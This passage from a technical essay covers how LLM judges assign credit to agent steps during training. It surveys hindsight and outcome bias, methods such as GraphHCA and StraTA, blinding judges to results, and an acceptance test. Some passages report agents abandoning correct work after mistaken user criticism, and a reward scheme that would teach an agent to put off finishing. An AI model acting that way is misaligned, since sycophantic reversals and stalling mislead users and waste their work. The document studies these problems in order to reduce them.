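WebShop has a mild version of this problem. It scores each purchase by how well the item matches the customer's request, but counts only the maximum score as a success. HCAPO trains with a reward of 10 for a success and 0 otherwise, so a nearly perfect purchase gets the same reward as a useless one.

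Blaming the last step produces a different error. Suppose every run ends with a "submit" action, and the judge gives −1 to the final step of each failed run and 0 to all other steps. A quarter of the runs fail for the agent that picks its tools evenly, so "submit" averages −0.25. Choosing A and choosing B both get 0, so the judge's scores give no information about which tool is better.

If the agent could only submit at that point, the penalty would change little. But suppose that one time in ten it rereads its answer first, which neither helps nor hurts. Rereading gets 0 and submitting gets −0.25, for an average of −0.225. Relative to that average, rereading earns +0.225 and submitting earns −0.025, although neither affects the result. Training would encourage the agent to put off finishing, perhaps until it ran out of steps.

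This harm depends on how the method spreads its labels. *StraTA* subtracts its penalty only from the flagged step, so a misplaced penalty stays on the wrong step. *AgentEvolver* sums rewards, so a bad label on "submit" also lowers the credit of every earlier step, including the choice of tool. A would then average −0.1 and B −0.4, which restores the correct gap of 0.30, and rereading would get the same penalty as submitting. However, the label would no longer single out any step. If the judge blames the tool call at step 9 for the customer number miscopied at step 2, the summed credit penalizes the copying mistake and all the sound steps in between equally.

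### Estimating success instead of judging it

Since the trouble comes from a model's guess at h, one option is to avoid guessing. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use Bayes' rule to replace the hindsight ratio with a ratio of success probabilities:

h(a|s, success) / π(a|s) = P(success|s,a) / P(success|s)

For the two tools this gives 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 and 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, the same ratios as before. This only requires estimating how often runs succeed, without imagining what a successful agent would have done.

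GraphHCA makes that estimate from the runs that training has already collected. It merges identical states from a group of eight runs into one graph and counts how often the agent took each action. It estimates a state's chance of success as 0.95 times the average chance of the states that follow it, weighted by those counts, where a final success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A step's credit is the logarithm of the next state's chance minus the logarithm of the current state's, with chances floored at 0.01 to keep the logarithms finite. The method standardizes these credits among the steps that leave the same state and adds them to GRPO's credit.

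When a state's value is the average of everything that followed it, a failed run can help to show that the state was promising. Zhu and colleagues tested the importance of averaging by gradually replacing it with the best result seen after each state. ALFWorld success fell from 95.7% with the plain average to 95.3%, 91.8% and finally 90.1% with the best result alone. This is direct evidence from training that valuing a step by the best result that ever followed it assigns credit poorly, at least in a game where later choices matter a great deal. Using the best result would also let a lucky success raise the estimate for tool B to match the other tool's, since the best result after either tool is a success.

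The ratio of success probabilities is valid for any task, but GraphHCA's shortcut equates the chance of success after an action with the chance in the state that followed it. That is exact only if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The tools violate this assumption because calling either one leads at random to a working result or an error. Ignoring the discount, the credit for either tool would be log(1/0.75) = +0.29 if the call worked and log(0.01/0.75) = −4.32 if it failed. A would still get more credit than B on average (−0.17 against −1.55), but the credit on a single run would depend only on whether the call happened to work.

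Counting successes for each action instead of each next state would fix this but introduce sampling noise. If four of the eight runs pick A and four pick B, B will have more successes than A about 6% of the time and the same number about 20% of the time. A judge that can read the odds in the log avoids this noise, so estimated probabilities are most useful when the log doesn't include the odds and many runs pass through the same state.

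Zhu and colleagues report that GraphHCA outperformed HCAPO with the 7-billion-parameter model, reaching 96.9% in ALFWorld and 82.4% in WebShop against HCAPO's 91.4% and 73.8%. It also reached 84.0% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 71.1% for GRPO. GraphHCA's own calculations took about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, while HCAPO's extra pass through the model took about 10 seconds.

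The same table weakens the case for HCAPO in another way. It lists GRPO at 75.4% on WebShop, more than nine points above the 66.1% that HCAPO used as its baseline and slightly above HCAPO's own 73.8%. HCAPO's figures in the table match those it had already published. Apparently, reported GRPO results on WebShop can differ between papers by more than the improvement that HCAPO claims there.

### What training runs have recorded

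The figures for the two tools, the gamble and the "submit" step are derived by assuming that a judge makes a certain mistake, and they don't show how often real judges make it. Training experiments have found a few related effects.

HCAPO reports that in ALFWorld the model easily recognised a final action such as cleaning an object as useful, but sometimes gave lower scores to the walking and opening that had to come first. The paper calls this "credit disconnection" and doesn't report how often it happened. It is the credit counterpart of GiGPO's late penalties. The cause may be the ratio rather than a preference for endings, since a robot looking for a sponge has many reasonable places to go and each is hard to predict.

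To correct this, they averaged each step's value with the next step's. With the larger model, this raised ALFWorld success from 91.4% to 96.9%, which suggests that the misplaced credit had been slowing learning. With the smaller model, success rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%. The formula moves credit back by a single step, so it couldn't help with a cause that lies seven steps before its symptom.

*StraTA* provides the clearest evidence that giving too much weight to retrospective judgments can hurt.

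| Weight of the self-judgment penalty (κ) | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

At a weight of 1.0, the penalty for a flagged step in a successful run equals the full reward for the success. WebShop success at this weight was lower than the 64.6% that the method achieved without self-judgment. The researchers attribute this to excessive reliance on the quality of the judgments. Their explanation is plausible, but a strong penalty could also do harm when the judgments are accurate, for instance by making the agent reluctant to explore.

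A penalty weight of 0.01 produced nearly the same WebShop success as 0.1, possibly because GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. When all the runs in a group earn almost the same reward, dividing by their small standard deviation can turn a difference of 0.01 into a large one. Giving a judge a small weight may therefore limit its influence less than a developer expects.

To check the agent's judgments, the researchers had GPT-5.5 review the same steps in 200 runs. The two agreed on 72.6% of steps before training and 90.1% after 50 training steps. At both points, GPT-5.5 disagreed with about one in five of the agent's flags. High agreement is weak evidence against outcome bias, however, because GPT-5.5 followed the same procedure on the same finished runs, and both judges could have marked down the same unlucky steps.

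## Choosing what the judge sees and correcting its verdicts

A second judge that reads the same finished run is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, so changing what the judge reads may help more than adding another judge. The developer can hide the result, cut the record off at the step in question, ask for a grade before showing the result, or give the judge the odds of each possible result.

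### Hiding the result

The easiest measure is to delete the lines that state the result, such as the final score or a "failed" label. The judge still reads every step, so it can see that the agent carried a cold mug away from the table to take it to the microwave. The developer loses little, because most of what a judge gained from the verdict in Yan and colleagues' study of regression tests was information the developer already had.

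The drawback is that the rest of the record often reveals the result. Even if the developer also deletes tool A's error message, the agent's next message will probably mention the failure, and the one after that may show a second attempt. Removing every trace leaves little of the record after the judged step.

How the developer removes the text also matters. The hospital-record audit *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* replaced the names of diagnoses in case summaries with a placeholder. A simple text classifier then found the right diagnosis for 52.5% of the summaries, up from 49.1% with the names left in, so the placeholder had apparently become a clue. Deleting the names did not have this effect. A marker such as "result removed" is safe only if it appears at the same place in successful and failed runs.

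### Cutting the record at the judged step

In *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues cut the judge's record right after the agent's message or tool call, before the tool replied. In the two-tool example, their judge would read the log and the call to A but not the error. It also gets the list of available tools but not its own verdicts on earlier steps, so a harsh verdict on one step cannot affect its verdict on the next.

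The prompt makes up for some of what the judge cannot see. If the agent says it will do something, the judge must assume the agent does it in the next step, unless the run ends there. The judge must report any error, including unnecessary actions.

Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then checked every step the judges had flagged in 225 trajectories from customer-service and data-science tasks. On a sample that all three checked, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

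| Judge | Flags checked | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

These percentages pool all the tasks. Pisupati and colleagues report slightly higher figures for their strongest judge, about 88% for the right step and 65% for the right reason. More reasoning greatly reduced false alarms, but even the better judges gave a poor reason for about a quarter of their flags, so a developer who feeds the critiques back to the agent should expect some to mislead it.

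The checkers looked only at flagged steps, so the table doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed. A judge that flagged one obvious mistake and ignored a hundred others would score 100%. On the data-science tasks, GPT-OSS-120B with high effort made 33 fully correct flags and Qwen3 made 19, so Qwen3 must have missed some errors that GPT-OSS-120B caught.

Because the checkers judged with hindsight, they may have excused a poor choice that turned out well, or agreed too readily with a flag on a sound choice that turned out badly. So the table doesn't show how often the judges were right about soundness. A developer who wants to know that should have people check a sample of steps while seeing only the cut record the judge read.

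Cutting off the record at each turn takes more computation, because the judge rereads the history every time. If a trajectory of 131,000 tokens has 64 turns of equal length, judging every turn separately means reading about 4.3 million tokens. Storing the model's processing of the opening text that these prompts share avoids much of that repetition.

The judge also can't see the later steps that would explain an odd-looking move. In one example from the dataset, a judge objected too early to a reasonable intermediate step in a data-science task. A blind judge will probably be too harsh on steps that prepare for something the agent has not announced. Asking the agent to state its plan before it acts would help, because the judge would then see the plan.

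A judge that doesn't need to see what happens later can also work while the agent is still running. Pisupati and colleagues had a judge review each message from a customer-service agent and ask for a single retry. The agent did slightly better when the judge's prompt included twenty critiques that the human checkers had approved. Other mixtures of examples made no significant difference.

### Grading first and revealing the result afterwards

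A judge can read part of the record, commit to a grade, and only then see the rest. The human evidence for this order comes from Sezer and colleagues' experiment on intentions and results.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tests a similar idea on agents whose users criticize their work. Before reading the user's reply, the agent lists its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence in each. If the agent was at least 50% confident in a claim and the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and revises the work only if it finds an error.

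Five Gemini models abandoned correct software patches after mistaken criticism in 8.9% to 28.4% of cases without the list, and in at most 0.23% with it. On difficult exam questions, the list cut the weakest model's rate from 70.2% to 14.9%, but the strongest model's only from 7.5% to 6.2%. Writing the same list after reading the complaint produced very little of this improvement, so the timing mattered more than the list. Bui also found that telling an agent to stand firm worked only by making it reject valid corrections as well.

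An agent defending its own work is in a different position from a judge grading someone else's work, and a complaint is not a result. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models. The experiment still supports making the first grade in a separate call and storing it where the judge cannot change it.

In the second call, the judge reads the rest of the run and may propose a new grade, but only if it quotes something the agent had seen before the step and ignored or misread. A program can check that the quotation comes from before the step. If the judge lowers its grade for choosing A from 80 to 62 but can quote only the error message, which came after the step, the grade stays at 80. The developer can also track the gap between the two grades to measure how much results sway the judge.

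This procedure can still introduce bias through the choice of which steps to re-examine. A judge that searches harder for overlooked warnings after a failure will find more of them in failed runs, even if successful runs contain just as many. The developer should therefore make the second call for successful runs too.

### Stating the odds

If the judge's prompt includes the success rates of the options, such as 90% for A and 60% for B, the judge doesn't have to estimate how risky the choice was. A program can calculate these rates from the log, and it counts entries more reliably than a model does.

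The judge still has to use the numbers properly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on problems with stated rates. For example, if 10% of cases have a condition, and a test detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a flagged case has a 50% chance of having the condition. Models that wrote out the calculation came close to the right answers. Asking them to attach weights to several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. A judge's prompt should therefore ask for the calculation and a single estimate.

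Telling the judge the odds helps against hindsight bias but not necessarily against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's subjects knew the risk of an operation, and the result still swayed their judgments.

The rates must also date from before the decision. Suppose A had worked in 9 of its 10 recorded calls and the log updates after each run. A judge that reads the log later will find 9 successes in 11 calls, or 82%, because the log now includes the failure the judge is supposed to disregard. A still looks better than B here, but in a shorter log one extra failure could reverse the order.

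Where no log exists, a developer can estimate success rates from many runs that passed through the same situation, as GraphHCA does to assign credit. These rates work as a training signal, but they are a poor standard for judging whether a decision was sound, because the agent could not have known them.

### Telling the judge to ignore the result

Telling the judge to ignore the result may not correct the bias, though it would be simpler than removing part of the record from the prompt. Such a warning made almost no difference to the people who judged the drawbridge case, and rewriting the lesson instructions helped only some of the models in Nakayashiki's experiment.

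A researcher can find out what judgment a model would have made without a piece of information by removing it and asking again, which is impossible with a person who already has the information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this method to measure how well two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, could act as if they did not know something.

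The researchers adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or promotion. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and a blind version that mentioned neither. The researchers measured the model's log odds of answering "yes" and compared each version with the blind one. A difference of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 79%.

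| What the model was asked to do | Average distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B | Average distance, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

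Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking a model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions reduced the average preference for some groups but did not eliminate it. The models also became more inclined to say yes, so the extra distance was not all bias for or against a group. Some of it may come from the added words, since the blind prompt had no such instruction. An answer can also move a long way on this scale without changing from yes to no.

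The results for user opinion were different. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, always included both sides' accounts, and changed only which side was the user's. Both models strongly favoured the user. Telling them to ignore which side was the user's helped a little, reducing GPT-4.1's preference but leaving most of Qwen's in place. But telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side, moving the gap from its original +9.34 to −5.94.

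Consulting a blinded copy worked much better. The researchers gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, but the models often didn't use it, and when they did, they sometimes left gendered pronouns in the prompt. The researchers therefore supplied properly redacted prompts and showed each model its copy's answer, which both models usually adopted. Their answers on race and gender were then closer to the blind ones than under any instruction and showed no significant preference for any group.

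The blind copy helped only partly when the bias came from the user's opinion. Qwen followed the copy 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, and both tended to follow it more readily when it agreed with the user. A judge that can overrule its blind copy may do the same with results, accepting a good blind grade after a success and overruling it after a failure.

Christian and Mazor did not test outcomes, and the two models they used are now old. "Ignore it" is also a worse instruction for a judge than for a lender, because a result is sometimes fair evidence, while race should never affect a loan decision. Instructions can help somewhat, as the warning about earlier reviews did in the experiments by Brown and colleagues, though that warning also prevented some useful corrections. A developer who can remove the result with a program does not need to rely on the model to ignore it.

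### How the result leaks into a blind judge

Cutting the record hides later events from the judge only if the text before the cut contains no trace of them. Summaries are a common source of such traces. Developers sometimes have a model summarize a long trajectory, and if that model has read the ending, it may write that the agent "called tool A despite its recorded failures". That description could be accurate even if the tool fails only 10% of the time, but the model probably wouldn't mention those failures after a success.

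*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* measured how much text written afterwards can reveal. It presented 1,053 emergency admissions in different forms and asked four models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information reconstructed from the record made on arrival | 25.4% |
| A summary that a model wrote from the hospital's later records, with summaries that named the diagnosis filtered out | 39.7% |
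| The patient's history as the discharge summary tells it | 45.3% |

Deleting every diagnostic term from all of the texts left the gaps just as large. Clues remained in words such as "melena", which means black stools that point to bleeding in the gut. A registered repetition with 1,091 other patients gave somewhat smaller gaps. These gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra detail would have been in a doctor's bedside notes from arrival, which the hospital's data did not include. The models were also diagnosing patients, not judging decisions. For a judge, the safe course is to summarize each part of a run using only the text up to that point.

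The judge may also remember the event itself. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models by giving them monthly snapshots of US economic data from 2005 onwards and asking for market predictions. Many models predicted falling prices for crisis months much more often when the prompt gave the date than when it gave the same data without a date. All six models from 2026 did this, as did four of the five from 2025, but none of the three 2024 models for which the effect was measurable did.

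Jia also put false dates on the data, and the pessimism tended to follow the date instead of the figures. Removing the date takes away this trigger but doesn't erase what the model remembers. Claude Haiku 4.5 still named the right year for 20% of the undated snapshots, when random guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. Jia also cites work by Li and colleagues in which telling models to respect an earlier cutoff date left a 52% performance gap compared with models that really didn't know what came later.

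A judge of agents faces the same problem when its tasks come from real life. It may remember how a famous software bug was eventually fixed, or what a company's shares did after the agent bought them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) describes a simple check, which gives the model only a company's name and a date and asks whether the share price rose or fell, allowing "unknown" as an answer. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after it announced a government loan, Llama-3.3-70B put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up" without any news in the prompt. For dates after its training data ended, the model almost never chose "up" or "down".

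A developer can ask a blind judge the same kind of question about each task and exclude the tasks it remembers. The developer needs to check the answers against the facts, because three small models in Jia's study readily gave directions but were right no more often than chance. Using invented tasks, or events from after the judge's training, avoids the problem of memory.

### What later evidence is good for

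Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, helps estimate how much is lost by removing later evidence. Ling gave a model the opening of a medical case and let it request one piece of information at a time, as a doctor would. In another condition, the same model read the completed case without the final diagnosis and ranked the most useful facts. A fresh call then made a diagnosis from the opening and the collected facts.

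After three requests, the diagnosis was right in 33.1% of 181 cases. With the three facts chosen in hindsight, it was right in 73.5%. Some requests repeated a known fact or found nothing, so three requests produced only 2.09 facts on average. With the same number of facts chosen in hindsight, the diagnosis was still right in 63.0% of cases. In 64.6% of cases, none of the model's six requests was for the fact it later ranked first. The model could solve all 181 cases with full information, so the gap may be different for harder cases.

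This is a good argument for letting a judge see later observations when it has to say what would have helped. It is a weaker argument for showing the judge the result, because Ling withheld the diagnosis. It also doesn't show that the model chose its questions badly. A blood test looks essential once it has come back abnormal, but the model had to choose before it knew that. When Ling offered a fixed menu of possible questions without their answers, the model did no better than with its own questions (31.7% for both). So a judge that faults an agent for not asking the question that turned out to matter is probably showing hindsight bias.

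### Dividing the work by question

Evidence that helps a judge answer one of the three questions about a step distorts its answer to another, so it is better to give each question to a separate judge than to ask one judge for a single verdict.

| Question | Who answers it | What they read | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the choice sound? | A blind judge | The record up to and including the choice, and the success rates available at that time | Credit for the step |
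| Did the choice contribute to the result? | A hindsight judge, with repeated reruns where possible | The whole record and the result | Debugging, and a list of steps for the blind judge to examine again |
| Should the agent act differently next time? | A program that counts results, and a model that writes lessons | All runs so far | The log of success rates and the agent's notes |

The result still enters training, but only once, as the reward for the whole run. The blind grade then adds information that the reward doesn't contain.

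The hindsight judge's list helps the blind judge catch some errors it missed. Suppose a run fails with an error at step 9 because the agent miscopied a customer number at step 2. The blind judge passed step 2 because it didn't compare the digits. The hindsight judge traces the error back and puts step 2 on its list. The blind judge is then asked whether the number in step 2 matches the customer's message, and it finds the mistake without being told that the run failed.

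If a run fails because A was unlucky, the hindsight judge may list choosing A as a mistake. The blind judge then checks whether the log supported that choice. The log shows 90% for A against 60% for the alternative, so the choice keeps its good grade. A complaint from the hindsight judge lowers a grade only if the blind judge can confirm it from what the agent knew at the time.

Asking the judge to look again is a hint that something went wrong. The developer can hide this by mixing in an equal number of the same kinds of question about steps from successful runs. The evidence for the parts of this method comes from other tasks, such as loan decisions and complaints about code, so a developer should test the whole system before trusting its grades.

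### An acceptance test

The two-tool scenarios work as a test because the right answers are known and the events are invented, so no judge can remember them. The tester writes 300 scenarios with different tasks and wording, each in the same six versions as before (A or B, with no result, a success or a failure). The thresholds below are starting points, not established standards.

| Check | Applies to | Pass |
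|---|---|---|
| The judge's input for the three endings | Blind judge | Identical, character for character |
| Labels for choosing A and choosing B, with no result | Every judge that grades soundness | A is GOOD and B is BAD in at least 285 of 300 scenarios |
| Label for A, with no result and after a failure | A judge that learns the result before its final grade | Changes from GOOD to BAD in at most 3 of 300 |
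| Label for B, with no result and after a success | The same judge | Changes from BAD to GOOD in at most 3 of 300 |
| Stated chance that the chosen tool fails | Every judge that estimates odds | On average within 2 points of the log, for each ending |
| Probability that the agent picked B, when the judge sees a failure but not the choice, and both choices were equally likely | Hindsight judge | On average between 75% and 85% (the right answer is 80%) |
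| The step at fault when a miscopied number causes the failure, and when A fails by chance | Hindsight judge | Names the copying step in the first case and no step in the second, in at least 270 of 300 each |

The limit of 3 changes in 300 separates good judges from bad ones fairly well. A judge that wrongly condemns 5% of unlucky choices would pass about once in 6,000 attempts, and one that does so 0.5% of the time would pass 93% of the time. The limit also rejects judges whose labels change at random. Such judges would add noise to training even if they had no bias.

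If the system summarizes the record first, the judge's input will differ between endings even when the summaries don't reveal the outcome. The tester should then ask the blind judge to guess whether each run succeeded, using equal numbers of successes and failures for each tool. Random guessing would get more than 164 out of 300 right less than 5% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the summaries contain hints about the outcome.

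A tester who wants to keep an instruction to ignore the result can check whether it works by using the conditions of Jhang's hindsight experiment. In the first set of calls, the judge estimates a probability without knowing the outcome. In the second, it learns the outcome and then estimates the probability from the situation alone. The third set is the same as the second but adds the instruction to set the outcome aside. If the estimates in the third set are no closer to those in the first than the second set's are, the instruction isn't helping.

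The fix depends on which check fails. If the inputs differ, the program that cuts the record has a bug. If the stated odds are wrong, a program can calculate them and put them in the prompt. If a judge changes its labels after learning the result, the developer should use the grade it gave before. But if the judge cannot tell A from B when it has the log and hasn't seen the result, changing what it sees is unlikely to help, and the developer needs a better model.
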